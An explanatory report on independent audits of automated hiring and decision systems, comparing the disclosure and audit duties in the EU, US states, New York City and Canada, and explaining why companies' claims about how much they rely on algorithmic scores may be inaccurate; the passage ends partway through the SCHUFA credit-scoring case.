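# Independent audits of automated decision systems, and how to check claims about reliance on their scores

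## What is an algorithmic impact audit, and how does it differ from a company's own assurance?

An algorithmic impact audit is an outside examination of how an automated decision system affects people. An automated decision system is any program whose score, ranking or recommendation plays a part in a decision about a person. Employers use such systems to sort job applicants, public agencies to flag benefit claims, and insurers to assess customers. In an independent audit, someone with no stake in the result tests the system against stated criteria. In a self-assessment, a company evaluates a system it sells or uses. The two may contain the same statistics, but they differ in who chose the tests, who could see the data and who decided what to publish.

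Suppose a woman applies online for a job at a chain of shops. The chain licenses its hiring software from a vendor, the company that builds and sells the system. The chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to decide about people. The software scores her CV and questionnaire answers at 64 out of 100. Someone, perhaps a manager at the chain or the vendor's staff when they set up the account, has chosen 70 as the cut-off, the score applicants need to go forward. A recruiter, who is the human reviewer, reads the applications that scored 70 or above and invites some of those applicants to interview. The woman gets a rejection email without anyone having read her application.

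Most hiring systems produce a simplified score that ranks candidates and informs a human decision, according to *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, the audit firm BABL AI's account of its own work. A score here can also be a label or a recommendation, such as "strong match".

In real hiring, some people drop out before the software scores anybody. In *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems*, the law professor Ajunwa (2021) describes a mother who could work only from nine to three and whose online form kept returning an error when she entered those hours, and a man of 53 who found that the menu of graduation years went back only to 2000. Both gave up, and the system may have kept no record of either. A vendor may also build a separate model for each type of job at each client, which can mean hundreds or thousands of models a year, according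 to *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a paper from the Brookings Institution. A clean audit result for one model may be no evidence about the model that scored a particular applicant.

### Three claims a company can make

If the rejected applicant complains, the chain and its vendor can defend themselves by claiming that the tool treats groups alike, that it predicts what its maker says it predicts, or that people make the decisions and the tool only advises. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company can be right about one and wrong about the other two.

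Vendors claim equal treatment so uniformly that, in Brookings' view, buyers struggle to tell them apart by that claim. The basic check compares outcomes across groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the system or process moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. An auditor can calculate both figures from the scores, the cut-off and the applicants' race and sex. Data on race and sex are often the hardest to get because applicants can usually choose whether to provide them.

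The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978 (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*). In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own rules, effective 31 July. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its part of them, and National Law Review reported a projected date of November 2026 for the final action. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that liability for disparate impact, the legal theory behind the impact ratio, would outlast the guidelines.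 An auditor can compute the ratio regardless, but the 0.8 threshold would carry less official weight as a warning line.

Equal selection rates don't show that a tool predicts who can do the job. A lottery would, over time, select every group at the same rate while predicting nothing. A tool can also forecast performance fairly well and still pass over one group. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer could defend such a tool by showing that it was predictive. Brookings, following the researchers Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, objects that this defence is nearly automatic for tools fitted to past examples with known outcomes, because such tools are predictive by definition. That is slightly overstated, since a model can fit accidental patterns in its training data and then fail on new applicants, a fault called overfitting that Ajunwa wants internal auditors to look for. But the objection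 rightly draws attention to what the tool predicts. For example, a tool trained on salespeople's total sales will learn to pick managers' favourites if managers gave those favourites the best leads.

The third claim is about people's role in decisions. HackerRank, which sells coding tests to employers, also offers a plagiarism detector. The summary of the detector's bias audit includes HackerRank's assurance that the tool "will never automatically drop candidates from the model prediction". Customers get a report, can replay the candidate's typing, and decide for themselves.

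An auditor cannot tell from the source code whether people make the decisions, even though the vendor's assurance may be true of the software. Two chains could have the same licence, the same model and the same 400 applicants. At one, the recruiter reads each application and forms a view before glancing at the score. At the other, the recruiter sorts the list by score and opens only the top 20. The vendor's assurance holds equally well at both, but at the second chain the score has decided the outcome for the 380 people whose applications were never opened. The difference lies in the recruiters' workload, instructions, screen layout and habits, which an auditor can find only in the deployer's records or by watching and testing the people who work there.

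*Code & conduct* (2024), a paper on audit regimes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly concludes that an audit should also review how a system changes the behaviour of the people who operate it, because a system that looks harmless in laboratory tests may still lead to discrimination in use.

Reliance is how far the score changes the final decision, with everything else about the case held fixed. Measuring it means comparing the final decision with the one the recruiter would have made without the score, so nobody can read it directly from a log. Companies can more easily count the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the score's recommendation, and the override rate, which is the share in which a human decides against it. Neither rate measures reliance, because a recruiter who agrees with the score nine times in ten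 may be following it or may be independently spotting the same strengths.

Ajunwa stresses that humans choose which variables a system considers and how to measure them, long before anyone applies. She is right that people always decide in this sense, but that doesn't support a company making the third claim, which concerns the end of the process, where a person could still set the score aside. The claim also matters legally. New York City's audit rule, for example, covers tools that "substantially assist" hiring decisions, so an employer convinced that its recruiters really decide may conclude that it doesn't need an audit.

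### Who checks, and who sees the result

Four kinds of check are in common use, and companies and lawmakers often swap their names.

| | Who does it | Against what criteria | With what evidence | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Usually the vendor or deployer, before the system goes into use | Foreseeable harms, from the company's own list or an official form | Design documents, plans, early tests | Management, and a regulator or the public where a law says so |
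| Internal audit | The company's own audit staff | Company policy, legal duties, professional audit standards | Code, data and records from inside the company | Management and the board, rarely outsiders |
| Certification | An outside certifying body | A scheme's list of requirements | Largely documents that the company submits, with interviews and samples | The company and its customers in full or summary; the public sees a mark or a short report |
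| Independent audit | Someone with no stake in the result | Criteria set in advance by a law or standard | Data, code, models and decision records that the auditor can test directly | The company, and at least in part the public or a regulator |

Specialists do not agree on the terms. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, treat independence and evidence as part of the meaning of "audit". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) keeps "audit" for examinations of the technology and prefers "assurance" for a broader review that also covers the organisation's processes, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. New York calls its yearly requirement a "bias audit", but *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids that name because the exercise measures only one kind of bias, disparate impact, and only for race and gender.

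An impact assessment has the advantage of coming early. OnLabor's *New York City Takes First Step Towards Regulating Automated Hiring* reports the law professor Andrew Selbst's view that one of its purposes is to make firms consider social effects while they can still change the design. But coming early also makes the assessment largely a forecast. For example, the company wrote its assessment before the woman with the 64 had applied.

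Internal auditors can see nearly everything, and they can check it every day. Ajunwa quotes the chief technology officer of HireVue, a company that sells automated video interviews, who argued that no company in the business should depend only on an outside firm, because checking the algorithms is its own daily responsibility. An internal audit can also have some independence. Under guidance from US bank regulators, a bank's internal auditors report "solely and directly" to an audit committee, not to the managers they examine. But outsiders can make little use of internal audits, because companies rarely publish them, as Verma and colleagues note, and the public does not regard them as credible.

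In certification, an outside auditor works mostly from the company's own documents. At BABL AI, the client first answers questions to establish whether it has done enough testing to qualify. It then uploads documents, and auditors check them against published criteria, interview employees and inspect samples of the test results. The auditors pass the client, fail it or call for minor remediation. The client does the bias testing, and the auditors verify that it did so properly. This is cheaper than repeating the tests, but the firm acknowledges that companies "can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" without its noticing.

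Hiring an outsider does not by itself make an audit independent. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls work that a company commissions from a separate organisation a "second-party audit", and it reports that experts disagree on what an independent auditor is. Two early cases in Brookings' paper show how much audits can differ. HireVue hired the firm O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, which read the documents for one assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders, but ran no analysis of its own on HireVue's data or models. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release. Pymetrics, another vendor of hiring assessments, gave researchers at Northeastern University its data and source code. They examined seven models, some of them drawn at random from recent clients, without telling the company in advance what they would do. They kept the right to publish and received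 their funding before they delivered results, but they did not disclose bias figures for the finished models.

Both audits concluded that the tools met the legal standard for non-discrimination. Readers could not tell from that conclusion alone that one auditor had tested the models and the other had only read about them.

### Where the proposal for compulsory audits came from

The argument for compulsory outside audits in hiring developed around 2021, starting from the weakness of lawsuits. A rejected applicant who suspects disparate impact needs statistics about the other applicants, but the employer holds them, and the vendor may claim that its method is a trade secret. Amazon built a CV-screening tool, found that it was biased against women and eventually shut it down, but the public learned of this only years later, when a Reuters reporter found out.

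Another law professor, Pauline Kim, had already argued in 2017 that US law allows employers to audit their algorithms for bias and correct them. Ajunwa went further, arguing that antidiscrimination law places a duty of care on employers, much as negligence law does, and that employers who choose to select people by algorithm fulfil this duty only if they audit regularly. She called this an "auditing imperative" in her title. She wanted both internal and external audits, with rules on keeping records, since an audit without the data is worthless, and she criticised a 2019 bill in Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, for leaving such rules out. To fill the gap in data on race and sex, she proposed a digital version of the tear-off sheet on paper application forms. Applicants would have to provide this information, and the software would hide it from decision-makers until after the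 decision. An outside body would carry out periodic audits and award a Fair Automated Hiring Mark, modelled on the LEED label for green buildings.

On balance, Ajunwa preferred a private certifier to a government one. She argued that agencies change direction with each administration, while a commercial certifier has a reputation to protect. Brookings, writing in the same period, saw the commercial relationship as the main danger, because auditors have to sell their services and that need will decide which of them survive. In finance, investors punish auditors who miss a fraud. Harm from a hiring algorithm falls on scattered individuals who mostly cannot see it, so there is no comparable pressure on its auditors. The Brookings paper therefore called for detailed standards, EEOC oversight and legal liability to support the audits. This position seems stronger, because Ajunwa was counting on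 job applicants to expose a mark that certifiers had awarded too freely, and applicants like the woman with the 64 cannot do that if they don't know they were scored.

Brookings also listed what an audit should examine, from the choice of training data to the ranking of candidates. The list does not include how closely recruiters follow the scores. The paper treats the scores as the most important outcome because they "generally determine who moves onto the next stage", which a company denies when it claims that its people decide.

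## Which laws require an independent audit, and which accept the company's own assessment?

Few laws require an outside audit of software that scores people. New York City's Local Law 144 requires one every year for hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to have a yearly outside audit. Most other laws accept the company's own assessment or require only a notice to the people affected. Many apply only if the decision relies on the score to a certain degree, which ranges from software deciding alone to software merely assisting a person.

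The wording matters a great deal to the two shop chains that use the same hiring software. The recruiter at one (the "reading chain") reads every application, while the recruiter at the other (the "sorting chain") opens only the 20 with the highest scores.

### Laws that apply when no human decides

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example when a person consents, but the company must then let that person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

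Read literally, "solely" is the most demanding condition in any of these laws. The reading chain does not meet it. At the sorting chain, the 380 people whose applications nobody opened could argue that the software alone rejected them, and the chain could answer that a recruiter chose whom to invite. The EU's highest court has interpreted the word more broadly, but the company still makes the first judgement about whether Article 22 applies. Its duty to explain the logic of an automated decision is clear only where the article does apply. If the company decides that it doesn't, an applicant may therefore never learn that there was anything to contest.

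Another GDPR duty has a lower threshold. A company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts using automated means to evaluate people systematically and extensively and basing significant decisions on the results. The duty is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so having a human at the end of the process does not exempt the company. The company makes the assessment itself and reviews it when the risk changes. It must consult the regulator if a high risk remains, but it does not have to publish anything.

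California's privacy agency chose a condition close to the GDPR's. Its regulations on automated decision-making, completed in September 2025, cover technology that a business uses to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. The regulations define the second phrase as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

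An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, but the agency dropped that wording after strong opposition from business. The change matters most for employers that fall between the two chains. The draft would probably have covered a recruiter who looks over every application and nearly always follows the score. Under the final rules, the employer can argue that a human was involved.

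Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it, which include notices and, with exceptions, a right to opt out. A business must also assess the risks itself before it starts using the technology, review the assessment at least every three years, and update it after a material change. It sends the agency summary information with an executive's attestation, and the full assessment only on request. The same regulations require many businesses to have a yearly cybersecurity audit by an independent auditor, who may be an employee, but they don't require an audit of the technology used to make decisions about people.

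### Laws that apply when a score influences the decision

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a lower threshold. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

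The provider, usually the vendor, judges whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. It must document that judgement before putting the system on the market and show the record to a regulator on request. The 2024 text also required the provider to register the exempted system in an EU database.

The vendor is poorly placed to make this judgement, because it makes a single assessment for both chains before either has installed the software.

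This problem largely disappears for software that scores applicants, because the exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, as Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their likely performance at work. The software that gave the rejected applicant a 64 almost certainly does this, so its vendor cannot avoid the high-risk duties by pointing to the recruiter's role. The exemption matters more for tools that do minor tasks, such as converting CVs into a standard format or finding duplicate applications.

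The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, take a similar position. According to Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, hiring tools may be high-risk if they materially influence employment decisions, even when a human makes the final decision. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the exemption in the guidelines as limited and dependent on the facts of each case.

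Under the EU AI Act, even high-risk systems rarely need an outside auditor. Providers of systems used in hiring, credit, insurance and public benefits carry out their own conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. In this procedure, called internal control, the provider verifies its own quality management and technical documentation. Only certain biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but not at fixed intervals. It must keep the documentation available to regulators for ten years, while the public can generally see only an entry in the EU database.

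Public bodies, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance, must themselves assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they first use it, and must notify the regulator of the results. A private employer such as the shop chain does not have to do this.

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable a few days before that date. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

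Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have imposed comparable duties, requiring deployers of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a law repealing and replacing it (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement drops the impact assessments. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the new law followed growing concern about overregulation, including from the Trump administration, which has sought to override state AI laws.

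The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it. The law applies to technology that businesses use to "materially influence" decisions about jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education or public services. The technology's output must be a more than trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

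The sorting chain clearly meets this definition. The reading chain meets it only if glancing at the score sometimes changes the recruiter's mind, and the chain may not know whether it does. The attorney general may issue rules with presumptions, examples and "objective indicators" of material influence. Such rules could help a good deal, because the statute gives no method for determining whether a score materially influenced a decision.

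Colorado requires deployers to notify people before using the technology and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, to describe in plain language the role it played. The rejected applicant can then ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and must not default to the system's output. But nobody independent checks the deployer's description of the system's role, so it is still the company's own account of how much it relied on the system.

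Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first fiscal year, enough for 40% of a full-time post. Deployers must keep records for three years, but the statute's examples are version identifiers, change logs and notes on fixes, and an investigator couldn't use these to find out how many applications the recruiter opened.

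Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes the employment part of Connecticut's SB 5 as "a heads-up, not an audit or assessment". The bill was signed on 27 May 2026 according to Proskauer (2026), or 29 May according to Holland & Knight (2026). The law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), covers employment technology whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, defined as one that "meaningfully alters the outcome". For tools deployed on or after 1 October 2027, employers must tell applicants before the decision that they use such a tool, what it is for, and what personal data it analyses. The vendor can take over these duties by contract.

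The law does give employers a reason to test. Using an automated tool is no defence against a discrimination complaint, but the state's human rights commission or a court may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, including how good and how recent it was, what it found and how the employer responded. A good audit may therefore be worth paying for if an employer expects complaints, but otherwise the employer has little reason to buy one. Applicants seldom complain when they don't know how the tool treated others.

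Connecticut's legislature also considered a pilot of outside verification. Its analysis of an earlier version of SB 5 described a programme in which the consumer protection department could approve up to five verifying bodies (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for such schemes, says the pilot is in another bill, HB 5222, and calls it voluntary.

### Canada's assessments of its own systems

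The Canadian federal government's rule for its own departments has the broadest scope. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since 2019, covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers. A department that scores benefit applications is therefore covered even if it shows that its officers usually exercise their own judgement.

Before putting the system into production, the department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four impact levels. The department answers the questions itself, publishes the results, and updates them on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change. From the second level up, it must also arrange a peer review, for instance by an academic or a specialist contractor, and publish the review or a summary. At the two highest levels,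 a human must make the final decision. Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt the department from the assessment, which avoids a weakness of laws whose coverage depends on human involvement.

Still, a peer review is not an independent audit, because the department chooses the reviewer and the review takes place before the system has made any real decisions. The directive also binds federal departments, not private employers, and publishing an unflattering assessment harms a department less than it would harm a company with competitors.

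### Yearly outside audits of large platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU can be designated as "very large", and must then pay for an independent audit at least once a year. LinkedIn, where many employers look for candidates, is one of the designated platforms. The duty doesn't depend on how much weight anyone gives to an algorithm's output, so a platform cannot avoid the audit by claiming that people make the decisions.

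The auditor examines whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks its services pose to society. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The report goes to the European Commission and the national regulator. The platform must publish it within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information. If the opinion is positive with comments or negative, the platform must also explain how it has acted on the auditor's recommendations, or why it has not.

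Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that auditors under this arrangement would become dependent on a few very large clients. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), expected traditional audit firms to dominate the work. They feared that these firms' standard procedures, subcontracting and tight deadlines would displace more ambitious ways of examining algorithms, and that inquiries into effects on society would become routine compliance work.

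Both papers appeared before platforms published the first reports in late 2024, so they describe what could go wrong but not how often it has. Their concern about standards seems the more serious one. The Act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify. An accountant can check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, but no comparable rules exist for judging whether a change to a recommendation algorithm was effective. Without them, an auditor may end up checking only whether the platform followed its own procedures.

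Even a thorough audit of LinkedIn under this Act would reveal little about the shop chain. It would cover the platform's conduct, including how it recommends content, but not the conduct of the employer that searches there and then ranks the applicants with other software.

### What California's two audit laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, but neither requires any company to undergo an audit.

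The final text of California's SB 813, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire a verifier or "to undergo a covered AI audit". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also calls the framework voluntary. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations will report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but they do not have to report what they found at the companies they assessed.

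Under the first version of the bill to cover AI, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI systems, and a certificate would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Lawmakers later reduced this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed the presumption. Under the final law, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A company gains less from an audit than it would have under the early versions, but an undemanding audit also cannot protect it from liability.

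AB 1405 regulates auditors. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. Registered auditors must meet rules on independence, keep their evidence for at least ten years and disclose the limits of each audit. A state agency will run a public register and take reports of misconduct, and auditors who break the rules can lose their registration. The audit report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

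A covered audit is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore do a covered audit of an employer's privacy procedures without checking whether its software rejects more women than men. An earlier version of SB 813 referred to whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security.

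AB 1405 is also unclear about in-house audits. The registration rule applies to any "person", but the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. A company's own audit staff do not obviously fit that definition, yet nothing in the definition of a covered audit excludes their work. The agency can issue regulations, which could usefully clarify this.

California's lawmakers have tried several times to require independent audits of AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 813* (2026) found that the state had not enacted such a requirement as of July. Early versions of bills on advanced AI models, health care and companion chatbots (programs that simulate a friend or partner) included one, but later versions dropped it. AB 1018, the bill most closely related to automated decisions about people, was still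 pending in July. It would require developers of systems used in consequential decisions to hire independent auditors and publish a summary of the auditors' feedback.

According to the committee, the state lacked rules on who may audit and to what standard more than it lacked interest in audits. It based this partly on a letter in which business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". But those groups were opposing AB 1405, and opponents of a duty have an incentive to say that the conditions for it are not yet in place. New York City required bias audits without first setting up a register of auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told CIO Dive that she saw the two laws as a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". If she and the committee are right, laws requiring audits should become easier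 to pass as the register takes shape.

American lawmakers have so far been more willing to require audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models than of automated decision systems. The committee reported that Illinois's legislature had passed a bill, SB 315, requiring yearly outside audits of the largest of these companies, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic, both leading developers, supported it. The audits would cover how developers manage catastrophic risks, so they would not help someone rejected by a hiring tool. In the same month that the Illinois bill passed, Colorado dropped even its self-assessment requirement for decisions about jobs and loans.

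### Who first judges how much a score counts

Under nearly all the laws that depend on whether a decision relies on a system's score, the regulated company is the first to judge whether it does. A regulator or court may disagree later, but only if it learns of the case. The exceptions avoid the question or make it matter less. For example, the Digital Services Act uses a service's size instead, and Canada's directive includes tools that only assist with a decision.

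The laws also differ in whether a company must record its decision that it is not covered. Under the EU AI Act, a vendor that claims the exemption must put its reasons in writing, so a regulator can later compare the claim with the facts. Colorado's law requires only deployers of covered technology to keep records, so a chain that concludes its recruiters aren't materially influenced doesn't have to record that conclusion under that law. A regulator would find it hard to tell that chain from one that never considered the question.

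The company's incentives are strongest where having a human reviewer exempts the system from the law, because a reviewer who spends a few seconds on each file costs much less than full compliance. California's conditions for human involvement are meant to address this, and a reviewer who only clicks "approve" would not meet them. But none of these laws requires anyone to measure whether a recruiter analyses the other information in a file.

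| Law | Reliance that brings a system under it | Who makes the assessment | How often | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (since 2018) | Decision "based solely on automated processing"; lower for the impact assessment | The company | Before starting; again when the risk changes | The company; the regulator in some cases |
| California privacy regulations (existing users comply by 1 January 2027) | Technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making | The business | Before starting; review at least every three years | The agency gets a summary, and the full text on request |
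| New York City, Local Law 144 | Tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions | An independent auditor | Yearly | The public sees a summary |
| EU AI Act, Annex III systems (from 2 December 2027) | Exempt if "not materially influencing" the outcome; never exempt if profiling people | The provider, for both the exemption and, in most cases, conformity | Before sale; conformity again after a substantial modification | Regulators; the public sees a database entry for most high-risk systems |
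| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Output used to "materially influence" a decision | No assessment required | Notice before use; explanation after each adverse decision | The person affected sees the notice and explanation |
| Connecticut, SB 5 (tools deployed from 1 October 2027) | A "substantial factor" that "meaningfully alters the outcome" | No assessment required | Notice before each decision | The applicant or employee sees the notice |
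| Canada, federal directive (since 2019) | Technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement | The department, with peer review from the second impact level up | Before production; then on a schedule and after changes | The public |
| EU Digital Services Act | None; applies to platforms with 45 million or more monthly EU users | An independent auditor, whom the platform pays | At least yearly | Regulators; the public, with redactions |
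| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (auditor registration from 2029) | None | Nobody has to; covered audits need a registered auditor | Not specified | The company that the auditor examined |

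## Why not take a company's word for how much it relies on a score?

When a company says its staff make the real decisions, the people making that claim usually gain if others believe it, and many of them don't know whether it is true. The claim may be right, but judges and regulators have examined several like it and rejected some.

### What vendors and deployers gain

A vendor of hiring software has a reason to stress automation in its marketing and human judgement in its legal filings. Employers buy the software to save recruiters' time, and it saves more time when recruiters read fewer applications. But regulators and judges are more likely to leave the vendor alone if recruiters read every application.

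Workday, which supplies personnel software to employers, has made both kinds of statement. Its website said the product could "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". ("Dispositioning" is recruiters' jargon for deciding what happens to an application.) When a job applicant, Derek Mobley, sued the company for discrimination, Workday told the court that it "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess or predict" applicants' chances of success. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the judge found this hard to reconcile with the website and with Workday's written answers, which described a feature that rates the match between an applicant's skills and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

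Neither statement is good evidence of how closely employers follow the ratings, because a company can exaggerate what its software does in marketing copy and play it down in a legal filing.

Most of the laws that depend on reliance impose fewer duties, or none, when a score plays a minor part in decisions, so a company gains by calling its score minor. Suppose an audit, notices and staff time would cost one of the shop chains $50,000 a year. It can avoid this cost by declaring that its recruiters decide, but it risks a $100,000 fine if the regulator checks and disagrees. If that happens to one such company in fifty each year, the expected fine is $2,000 a year, and the chain saves an average of $48,000 a year by understating its reliance.

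These figures are invented, but the comparison works for any others. Understating pays when

p × F < C

where p is the yearly chance that a regulator checks the company's account and rejects it, F is the fine, and C is the yearly cost of complying. With a $100,000 fine, the chance would have to exceed 50% before complying became the cheaper choice. With a 2% chance, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 million.

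Vague laws lower p further, because a regulator who does check may be unable to prove that a score "materially influenced" anything. An unfavourable audit adds to C, since a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published impact ratio of 0.6. Colorado's 60-day correction period can reduce F to zero for a company that fixes the violation in time. Fines that accumulate daily, private lawsuits and bad publicity all discourage companies from understating their reliance. Honesty does too, but the formula leaves it out, so the comparison can't predict how many companies will understate. It shows only that a small fine and rare checks give them little financial reason not to.

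### How an honest account can be wrong

A company can give a false account of how much it relies on a score without lying. Suppose a regulator asks the head of personnel at the sorting chain how its recruiters work. She replies that they consider every application, because she is going by the company's written policy. She doesn't know that a recruiter with 400 applications and one free afternoon sorts the list by score and opens only the top 20.

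Most organisations rely on more AI and algorithmic tools than they recognise, according to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers. The firm recommends keeping an inventory of tools and recording why reviewers followed or overrode their output. It also recommends that lawyers direct any significant audit, so that legal privilege protects the analysis, and that the company prepare its public disclosures separately. This advice is sensible for a company that expects lawsuits, but it could also let an employer keep confidential an audit's finding that its recruiters nearly always follow the score.

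Vendors tend to know even less about how their customers use the scores. Workday told the court that customers may "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its features. Its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data except under a court order. It can see whether a customer has switched on the AI features, but that doesn't show what recruiters do with the ratings.

The published audit of HackerRank's plagiarism detector adds little to the vendor's assurance that customers decide for themselves. In the data behind the audit, the detector flagged about a fifth of some 5,800 applicants. HackerRank's summary doesn't include how many of those applicants customers then rejected, or how many of the detector's reports anyone opened. HackerRank ran the bias tests itself and inferred candidates' sex and race from their names, citing its data protection contract with customers. The auditor,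 BABL AI, passed the testing but expressly did not determine whether New York City's law covers the detector. Coverage depends partly on how much the detector contributes to customers' decisions, and the only evidence of that contribution is HackerRank's description of what customers can do.

Government agencies also give incomplete accounts of their software, even though they have no product to sell. In 2023 New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, criticised how New York City governed its agencies' use of AI. A follow-up audit on 27 August 2026 found that the city had only partially implemented each of his three recommendations, Smart Cities Dive reported. The city still relied on agencies to report their own tools, some risk assessments were voluntary, and there was no complete inventory, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*.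 The city's technology office replied that its latest yearly report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools, though a longer list can still be incomplete.

The gaps in New York State's own inventory are easier to identify. Zou (2026) found in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies reported using AI in a way that could directly affect the public. The motor vehicles department listed two tools but left out the facial recognition it had used since 2010 to detect fraud. The State Police did not appear in the inventory, although they use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service that another agency listed. Some gaps may be legitimate, since agencies can ask the state to withhold a tool for safety or privacy reasons.

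Other gaps probably come from the definition. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told Zou that agencies could differ on whether it covers routine internal uses such as ranking permit applications or flagging cases for investigation. An official who thinks of a flag as an internal convenience will leave it out in good faith. The comptroller's audit and the gaps in the state inventory concern whether agencies can list their tools. Listing tools is easier than describing how much staff rely on them, so agencies' accounts of reliance deserve at least as much caution.

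### SCHUFA and the banks

A German bank refused a loan to a customer, known in court papers as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, the agency told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions.

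If SCHUFA was right, the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions did not apply to it. The German court hearing the case asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) for an interpretation. It also told the CJEU that banks refuse customers "in almost all cases" when their score is too low.

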